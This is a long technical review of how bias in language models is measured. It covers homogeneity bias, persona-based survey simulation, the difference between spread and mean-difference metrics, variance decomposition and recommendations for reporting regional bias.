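In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) looked for this bias in ChatGPT. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for 30-word texts about eight groups, which combined four racial or ethnic groups (African, Asian, Hispanic and white Americans) with two genders. They used 13 formats, such as a biography, a social media profile or a horror story, and collected 500 texts for each of the 104 prompts.

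They then embedded each text with BERT and calculated the cosine similarity between every two texts from the same prompt, or 124,750 pairs per prompt. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice, he".

Pairs of texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar than pairs about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was 0.037, and nearly all of it came from Hispanic Americans. If similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60% of the time. For women and men, the figure is 51%.

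The reported standard errors, all under 0.001 for these differences, are too small because they are calculated as if 13 million pairs were independent observations, although each text belongs to 499 of them. Better evidence for the racial differences is that they appeared with all seven embeddings the researchers tried. The overall gender difference also appeared with all seven, but its direction among Asian and white Americans depended on the embedding.

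Part of the racial difference came from subject matter, because ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority. But the minority texts were still more alike when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain fewer and more stereotyped texts about minorities, but they couldn't check this.

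### Is the sameness in the texts or in the embeddings?

An embedding model also learns from human text, so it might place texts about minorities close together regardless of their content. Using seven embeddings offers limited protection against this, because all seven came from BERT and related models, which could share the fault. For example, BERT's embeddings of rare country names lie closer together than its embeddings of common ones.

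Two answers to the same prompt can also look similar because they share a language, topic, length and style. An earlier study took a similarity of about 0.7 as a sign of sameness, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that these shared features account for much of it. This matters less for Lee and colleagues' comparison, since every group had the same formats and length limit, but the embedding model could still treat the groups differently.

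Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, removed the embeddings. They had GPT-4 complete sentences about 18 activities with a single word or expression, for example the sport that "an American person named Tanisha" is playing. They used 15 first names for each of the eight groups and collected 50 completions per name. The measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen completions differ:

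P_d = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of completions that give answer i. If half of the answers are "tennis" and half are "basketball", P_d is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If 90% are "basketball", it falls to 0.18.

Neither white Americans nor men consistently had the more varied completions. These are some of the values by race:

| Activity | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
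| Commuting | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Preparing food | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Reading | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Using a phone app | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The differences also seemed very sensitive to wording. When Lee and Lai replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts, they reproduced only 7 of the 72 differences between groups, although they had expected about 60.

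That test was too strict, though. It counted a difference as reproduced only if the original value fell inside the new 95% interval, and the intervals are implausibly narrow. For sports, P_d was 0.72 for white Americans (95% interval 0.64 to 0.79) and 0.67 for Black Americans (0.57 to 0.75). These intervals overlap heavily, yet the interval for the standardised difference runs only from 1.22 to 1.41. One would get that width from 1,000 independent observations per group, which is also the number of times Lee and Lai resampled their data, but each racial group had only 30 names. The figure of 7 of 72 may therefore overstate how much the wording matters, but the lack of a consistent direction across activities doesn't depend on these intervals.

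The two studies can also both be right, because they measure different kinds of variety. GPT could have Black characters play as many different sports as white characters and still tell their stories in the same few phrases. The freedom to choose a topic may also affect the results. When Lee and Lai used more general prompts, the completions for men were consistently more varied than those for women, though there was still no consistent difference by race. The evidence supports homogeneity bias in GPT-3.5's short texts about racial minorities, but not a general rule that language models write less varied text about subordinate groups.

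### Models that stand in for people

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey respondents by telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age, race or country. The model's answers can then be compared with those of real people, a comparison that homogeneity studies lack. If the model's answers for a group vary less than those of its actual members, the model makes the group look more uniform than it is.

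*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups in the United States. The questions were open-ended, and many were about politics or life in a particular group. The models' answers were less varied than the people's on nearly all of the four measures used. When answers were sorted into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Two of the four measures don't use embeddings, so a biased embedding model can't explain the whole result. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described having their pronouns ignored. The paper quotes more complicated human answers, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they" and another that mentions misconceptions about pronouns and about who counts as non-binary.

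Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame training that rewards the most likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. If 60% of people would answer yes and 40% no, the standard training objective gives the best score to a model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which preserves the disagreement.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) suggests that later stages of training reduce the spread. Ziaei had models answer World Values Survey questions while playing real respondents from 12 countries. For each country and question, he divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the respondents' answers, so a ratio of 1 means the two varied equally. Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22 after learning only to predict text, and 0.59 after further training on instructions and good responses. GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.58 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.65.

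The most accurate model, which Ziaei trained further on survey answers, had a ratio of 0.50 overall. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the rich Western countries, but 0.11 in Nigeria. This pattern is closer to homogeneity bias, because the model reduced the spread within some groups far more than within others.

Too little spread can partly help a model's accuracy. Always giving the most common answer for each country and question would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model Ziaei tested, but the answers would not vary within a country. A good guess about one person is usually a typical answer, so a model can predict individuals fairly well and still poorly represent how much a population disagrees.

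Making the output more random doesn't solve the problem. Raising the temperature of Ziaei's most accurate model from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of its answers and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4 but was still less varied than people on three of the four measures. Too little variation is also common in models that have detailed data about the individuals they imitate. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which such "digital twins" varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes.

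### What is supposed to vary?

HERB measures a different kind of variation from homogeneity studies, so these findings need not contradict it, even though it would give a model a better score for varying less. HERB gives each country one position and compares the countries, on the premise that a model should judge them alike. Homogeneity studies compare many portrayals of the same group, whose members differ.

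Suppose four models each invent four characters from country X and four from country Y, and a researcher rates each character's honesty from 0 to 10.

| Model | Characters from X | Characters from Y | Gap between averages | Range within X | Range within Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
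| N | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Model K fails both tests because it applies a rigid stereotype to each country. It gives everyone within a country the same score, and the countries' scores are too far apart. Only M treats the countries alike and gives different scores to people within each. The gap between averages doesn't distinguish M from L or N, and the range of all eight characters' scores doesn't distinguish M from K, because it is 2 to 8 for both.

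Strictly speaking, only N has homogeneity bias, because it portrays one country's people as more alike than the other's. K and L portray the people of both countries as equally alike, so Lee and colleagues' comparison would not reveal a problem. To detect their failure, a researcher needs an outside standard for how much people vary, such as a survey.

Real models can behave much like K. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models descriptions of 14,000 real respondents from 28 European countries, using attributes such as country and personal values, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as those people. They report how much of the variance in each model's answers the attributes explain, both in units of human variance and as a share of the model's own variance. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the model's total variance in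 units of human variance, and subtracting the first figure from that total gives the variance that the attributes don't explain.

| Source | Explained by the attributes | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

In Gemini's answers, differences between people with different attributes are about three times too large, while differences among people with the same attributes are about a third of what they should be. These errors largely offset each other, so the total variance is only 11% below that of real people. Asking the models again added little variation, only 12% of the unexplained human variance.

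In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found similar exaggeration in four Claude and Llama models. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

Smaller differences in that study are less certain. Chen and colleagues calculated the human shares from the full surveys but the models' shares from about 100 people per question, and sampling noise inflates shares calculated from small samples. With seven groups and 100 answers, an attribute with no effect would still seem to explain about 6% on average, and with dozens of countries the figure would be much higher. Noise can't account for a rise from 10% to 60%, but it could account for much of the typical excess for American attitudes, which was 3 to 10 percentage points.

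Models sometimes understate the differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared human and simulated answers about politics, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites, and found that models often gave very similar answers for groups whose human answers were quite different. The choice of questions may be part of the reason. A stereotyped answer about gender roles is easy to guess from someone's politics, but knowing their age or education is little help in predicting which website they will like.

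### Scoring the distance from a target

Since spread can be too high or too low, a score needs a target. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, use the spread between groups in a real survey. They divide the median distance between the model's groups by the median distance between the survey's groups, and call the ratio A. The score is

S = min(A, 1/A).

If the survey's groups are typically 0.2 apart, a model whose groups are 0.1 or 0.4 apart gets 0.5, and a model that matches the survey's spread gets 1.

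A model can have the right amount of spread between groups but give the wrong answers for each group. For example, it could swap the answers of young and old people without changing the median distance. Da Silva and colleagues therefore also use a rank correlation to check whether the same pairs of groups are far apart in the model and in the survey. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median correlation was only about 0.06, even though the models' answers for individual groups were fairly close to the survey's on average.

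Survey results are a sensible target when a model simulates opinions. For a trait such as honesty, someone who accepts HERB's premise would set the target for differences between countries at zero, but the target for variety among the characters within each country would still need to be above zero. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* takes a similar view of diversity in general, and proposes a framework in which the people affected specify their own context and values.

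Measuring either kind of spread doesn't detect every failure. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes stereotyping from erasure, in which a group hardly appears in a model's output. If a model makes nearly every "European" character French, a test that names each country won't reveal it. The researcher would have to ask the model for European characters and count their nationalities.

### What a spread of zero can mean

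Model L's spread between countries is zero because it applies one stereotype to everyone. A model that refuses to rate any country will also have zero spread if the researcher records each refusal as a neutral answer. This matters in practice because *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested 30 models and found that instruction training mainly makes them abstain. The associations may remain and affect a later choice. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rated three Chinese provinces equally trustworthy but favoured some over others when it had to choose.

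A spread of zero can also mean that a model misses a real difference between subgroups. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared mental health patients simulated by language models with population data. In the population, average severity differed by 0.24 points between Hispanic and white people, but in the simulations the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Equal treatment is the wrong standard here, because someone using the simulations to plan services would overlook this difference in need.

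A researcher can distinguish these explanations by counting refusals separately from neutral answers and by asking a few extra questions. Asking for several portrayals of each country would reveal a single stereotype like model L's. Questions with known answers, such as infant mortality, would test whether the model lacks information about the countries. If a model gives every country the same rating for honesty but ranks them correctly on infant mortality, it evidently has some information about them. If it gives every country the same answer on infant mortality too, it may have very little.

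## When is spread the better measure, and when a difference in averages?

A mean-difference score compares two groups that the researcher has chosen in advance. A measure of spread is more useful when there are many subgroups and nobody knows which ones the model treats differently. With only two groups, the two scores give almost the same information.

### Three families of metrics

Czarnowska and colleagues collected 26 bias metrics in their review and found that 22 fit three general formulas. All three use a score φ for each group, such as the model's accuracy on sentences that mention the group, and a function d that compares scores.

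Pairwise metrics compare every group with every other group:

(1/N) · Σ d(φᵢ, φⱼ)

where N is the number of pairs. Background metrics compare each group with a reference β, such as the result for all test sentences or for a privileged group:

(1/N) · Σ d(β, φᵢ)

where N is the number of groups. Multi-group metrics put all the scores into a single function, such as the standard deviation or the range:

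d(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

Of the 22 metrics, 12 are pairwise, eight use a background and two are multi-group. Ten of the 12 pairwise metrics originally covered only two groups.

HERB's sparseness is a pairwise metric in which φ is a region's descriptive vector and d is the distance between two vectors. But a researcher can measure spread with any of the three formulas. If a model gives four countries scores of 2, 2, 8 and 8, the average difference between pairs is 4, the average distance from the overall average is 3, and the sample standard deviation is 3.46. The families also overlap mathematically, because the average squared difference between pairs is always twice the sample variance (24 and 12 here).

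Regardless of its family, a metric is therefore a mean-difference score or a measure of spread depending on whether it keeps the sign of the differences and whether it averages the subgroups before comparing them.

### Why metrics disagreed on the same models

Czarnowska and colleagues tried the metrics on three models built on RoBERTa. Two classified sentences as positive or negative, and one picked out names of people and places. The test sentences covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability, but the name-finding model was tested only on nationality.

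Even metrics from the same family disagreed. Two background metrics compared each gender group with all the test sentences, one by false negatives (positive sentences that the model called negative) and the other by false positives. The first showed a prominent bias for cisgender people, because the model misjudged positive sentences about them unusually often. The second showed none. Czarnowska and colleagues suggest that the choice of φ may matter most. Replacing a mean difference with a spread won't help if φ measures the wrong kind of mistake.

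Some disagreements came from the arithmetic. In their original form, both of these background metrics add up the groups' differences without dividing by the number of groups, so a longer list tends to give a higher score. A third metric, the Disparity Score, adds up the differences between pairs but divides by the number of groups rather than the number of pairs. With 13 disability groups there are 78 pairs, so the score is six times too high. HERB's hierarchical score is too low because its formula divides by the number of pairs twice.

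Averaging also hid differences that affected only a few groups. In the sentiment tests, nationality showed the least bias of the seven attributes, but grouping countries by GDP could have hidden a strong bias against one country. The differences between the six GDP groups were small but probably real. Chance alone would produce differences like these about 1.6% of the time in one sentiment model and far less often in the other.

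### How the two kinds of score are related

Suppose two groups' scores differ by D. Each lies D/2 from their average, so the squared distances add up to D²/2. The sample variance divides this sum by the number of groups minus one, which is 1, and the standard deviation is its square root:

s = |D| / √2

With two groups, the signed difference is the better choice because the standard deviation loses the sign and adds no information. For scores of 2 and 8, the difference D is 6 or −6, depending on the order of subtraction, while the standard deviation s is about 4.24 in either case.

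With subgroups inside categories of equal size, the two kinds of score measure different parts of the same total:

total variance = variance between category averages + average variance within categories

These variances are calculated by dividing by the number of scores. The equation holds because a country's distance from the overall average is its distance from its continent's average plus the continent's distance from the overall average. Squaring this sum gives an extra term, the product of the two distances multiplied by two. This term cancels when added up over a continent's countries, because their distances from the continent's average add up to zero.

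If two continents' averages differ by D, the first part of the variance is D²/4. When the countries in one continent score 2 and 2 and those in the other score 8 and 8, this part is the entire variance, so only a measure of spread across the continents' averages can detect the difference. The standard deviation of those averages is their difference divided by √2, or 6/√2 ≈ 4.24.

Real results will usually show both a difference in averages and a spread within each group. If one continent's countries score 2 and 6 and the other's score 5 and 9, the averages are 4 and 7. The variance between the continents is 2.25 and the average variance within them is 4, so the difference in averages accounts for only 36% of the total variance of 6.25.

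### Closing one gap can widen another

A developer who reduces only the mean difference can increase the total variance. Suppose two countries on one continent score 4 and 6, and two on another both score 7. If retraining raises the 6 to 10, both continents average 7 and the mean difference falls from 2 to zero. But the total variance triples from 1.5 to 4.5, and the lowest-scoring country still scores 4.

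Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, studied this problem in classifiers that make decisions about people. They gave each person a benefit b of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favourable one and 0 for an undeserved unfavourable one. They then measured inequality with an index from economics:

E = (1/2n) · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

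where n is the number of people and μ is the average benefit. The index is half the variance divided by the squared average, so it splits into a part between groups and a part within them, as the variance does.

In one of their examples, two classifiers judge the same ten people, who belong to three groups. The total inequality is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Applying the formula to the groups splits each total into its components.

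| Classifier | Wrong decisions | Average benefit of each group | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1, 1.25, 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Second | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second classifier treats the groups equally on average but makes more mistakes and treats individuals less equally. Which classifier treats the groups more equally also depends on the choice of φ. If φ is the share of people accepted, the first classifier accepts 50% of every group, while the second accepts 50%, 25% and 75%.

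Speicher and colleagues also proved when this conflict must arise among classifiers that all meet some accuracy requirement. If the classifier with the least inequality between groups doesn't also have the least total inequality, choosing it over one that does must increase inequality within groups by more than it reduces inequality between them. There is no conflict if the same classifier has both the least inequality between groups and the least total inequality.

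They found the conflict when predicting which of 5,786 criminal defendants in the United States would reoffend within two years. They trained a series of classifiers under increasingly strict requirements to make false negatives equally common for white and non-white defendants. As the requirement tightened, inequality between the two groups fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality also rose over part of the range of strictness.

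With groups defined by race and gender, inequality between groups never exceeded about 0.01 for one type of classifier, while total inequality reached about 0.6. Racial gaps can still be important, because much of the inequality within groups comes from ordinary mistakes about individuals, and Lum and colleagues regard inequality between individuals as a different problem from gaps between demographic groups. The same arithmetic applies to countries within continents, but these experiments didn't involve language models, so they can't show how often the conflict arises in those models.

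### Direction, and who is worse off

Unlike a spread, a signed difference shows which group the model favours. But metrics for more than two groups rarely have a sign; Czarnowska and colleagues tested 15, and only two did.

The sign of a category's average can still mislead about some of its subgroups. In the professor test by AlDahoul and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the person from the Global South 75% of the time. It chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison, but people from Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait in only 24% to 31% of comparisons. When the two people's countries had equal incomes, the estimated chance of choosing the person from the Global South was 35%.

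A spread doesn't show how many subgroups are at a disadvantage. If four countries score 4, 4, 4 and 8, or 4, 8, 8 and 8, the standard deviation is 2 and the range is 4 in both cases, but the model favours one country over the other three in the first case and puts one below the other three in the second. The signed distances from the average show this difference, since they are −1, −1, −1 and 3 in the first case and −3, 1, 1 and 1 in the second.

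Signed results can also cancel between test questions. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* describes two gender tests, one on reference letters and one on yes-or-no decisions, in which individual questions had large effects. Within each model, some effects favoured men and others favoured women, so the average net scores were only 0.14 and 0.04. A measure of spread across the questions would have shown those effects.

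### Units a reader can understand

A mean difference usually has a clear unit, so a reader can judge whether half a percentage point on a loan or 20 fewer job offers per 100 applications matters. The standard deviation has the same unit but is harder to picture, and the variance is in squared units. The range is easy to understand but depends on only two subgroups. HERB's sparseness has no everyday unit, so a value of 0.07 means little without other values to compare it with.

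Ratios are easy to understand but can exaggerate small differences. Error rates of 1% and 4% have a ratio of 4, while rates of 50% and 80% have a ratio of only 1.6, although the second gap is ten times as large. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore advise against giving a ratio without the original scores.

The index used by Speicher and colleagues is also relative. In one of their examples, group A contains 70% of the people who should get a negative result and group B contains 30%. A classifier with false positive rates of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B has an inequality of 0.06 between groups. Swapping the rates lowers it to 0.04, although the gap of 0.2 and the variance weighted by group size stay the same. The index changes because it divides by the squared average benefit, which is lower when the larger group has the higher error rate. That may be a good reason to call the first classifier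 worse, but a reader who sees only 0.06 and 0.04 might think the gap had shrunk.

### Lists of subgroups, and the data they require

Both kinds of score depend on the list of subgroups, but a difference in averages also depends on where the researcher draws the line between categories. AlDahoul and colleagues took their list of the Global South from a published classification. When asked to classify the countries, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all put Bulgaria, Malta and six other places from that list in the Global North. Moving the Gulf states out of the Global South would raise GPT-4o's average for the remaining countries, even if none of its choices changed.

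For a fixed set of country scores, moving a country from one category to another changes how much of the spread is between categories and how much is within them, but not the total. Speicher and colleagues proved that dividing groups further, for example by gender as well as race, can never reduce the part between groups. If every person is a separate group, that part equals the total.

Measuring spread takes more data than measuring a difference in averages, because it requires a usable result for every subgroup. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question ten times for each of 50 countries in a continent, and the true chance of "yes" is 50% for all of them. The standard error is about 2 percentage points for the continent's average, but about 16 for each country's result. Making every country's result as precise as the continent's average would take 50 times as many answers. With too few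 answers, noise also makes the measured spread too high.

Comparing places in pairs takes even more queries. The 197 countries in the study by Kerche and colleagues form 19,306 pairs, so asking one question about each pair in both orders takes 38,612 queries, while rating each country five times would take 985. Forced comparisons can reveal preferences that don't show up in ratings, but Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a choice also suppresses ambiguity and nuance.

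### Counting choices without counting regions

A simpler score avoids comparing regions at all. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced FAZE, short for Framework for Analysing Zonal Evaluation, which counts how often a model picks a region when the question gives no reason to prefer either one. One prompt asks whether an Israeli or a Mexican company has the friendlier work environment. The formula is

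FAZE = 10 · (number of prompts − number of "unknown" responses) / number of prompts

A response counts as "unknown" if the model declines to choose, calls the options equal or asks for more information. The researchers gave 100 prompts to ten models between July and September 2024. GPT-3.5 scored highest at 9.5, GPT-4o scored 5.8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest at 2.5. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are of little use for choosing a model today.

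FAZE doesn't depend on which region the model picks. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions comparing India with the United Kingdom, and each picks a country in 60 of them. One always picks the United Kingdom, and the other picks each country 30 times. Both have a FAZE score of 6, but the standard deviation of their selection rates is 42 percentage points for the first model (60% and 0%) and zero for the second (30% for each country).

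The same problem occurs in real models. Applying the FAZE formula to AlDahoul and colleagues' refusal counts gives nearly identical scores to models with opposite preferences.

| Model | FAZE formula | Global South chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0 | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 10.0 | 14.9% |

Some choices may not depend on the regions. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first person listed in 75% of the prompts. AlDahoul and colleagues could separate this tendency from a regional preference because they presented every pair in both orders. The FAZE study asked each question once, so a model that always picked the first option would get a score of 10.

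Selection rates need a different set of questions, in which every region appears many times and in both positions. Unlike FAZE, they also fail to flag a model that picks at random between equally qualified applicants. Such a model has almost no spread, but someone might still prefer one that says it has no basis for choosing, so the share of refusals is worth reporting next to the selection rates.

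### What to report

Czarnowska and colleagues recommend starting with the question, then choosing a φ that reflects the relevant harm, and only then deciding how to compare the groups. For regional bias, this could lead to the following choices.

| Question | Main result | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model favour Europeans over Asians? | Signed difference between the averages, with an interval | The result for every country |
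| Does it treat European countries alike? | Standard deviation corrected for noise, with an interval | Each country's signed distance from the average |
| Does a person's region matter at all? | Total variance, split between and within continents | The share of questions the model declined to answer |
| Is it unfair to people from Kenya? | Kenya's signed difference from the other countries, with an interval | The task, and how many decisions would change |

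Every such report should include the results for individual countries, because readers can use them to calculate other scores. They can also reveal mistakes in the test. Gemma 3n E2B chose Georgia more often than almost any other country in the Global South, and in 40% of those cases it gave Georgia's closeness to the university as the reason. It apparently often confused the country with the American state. This confusion would have affected a standard deviation, but the standard deviation alone would not have revealed the cause.

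An uncertainty interval matters as much for a spread as for a difference, but researchers may have to calculate it themselves. When Lum and colleagues reviewed fairness software in 2022, most tools handled only two groups. Microsoft's Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT could summarise the spread over many groups, but neither reported the uncertainty in that spread.

Neither kind of score is enough to rank models on its own. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* compared the rankings from eight signed gender tests using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for complete agreement. W was 0.07, no better than chance. The rankings also disagreed for six weaker models with larger differences in ability. The direction of the bias depended on the task, as most tests that forced a decision favoured women, while freely written text tended to follow traditional stereotypes. Berrayana,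 Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, likewise found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. Anyone claiming that one model is less biased than another should therefore state the task and the φ used.

A good report on GPT-4o's choices as a professor would start with the signed difference. GPT-4o chose people from the Global South about 50 percentage points more often than people from the Global North. The report would then list the Global South countries' selection rates, which run from 24% to nearly 100%. Each rate comes from about 768 comparisons, so its standard error would be at most 1.8 points if the comparisons were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same 32 opponents recur, but noise is still unlikely to explain much of a range of over 70 points. The report would also include the 35% estimate for countries with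 equal incomes and its 95% interval of 23% to 49%, because that estimate reverses the direction of the overall difference.
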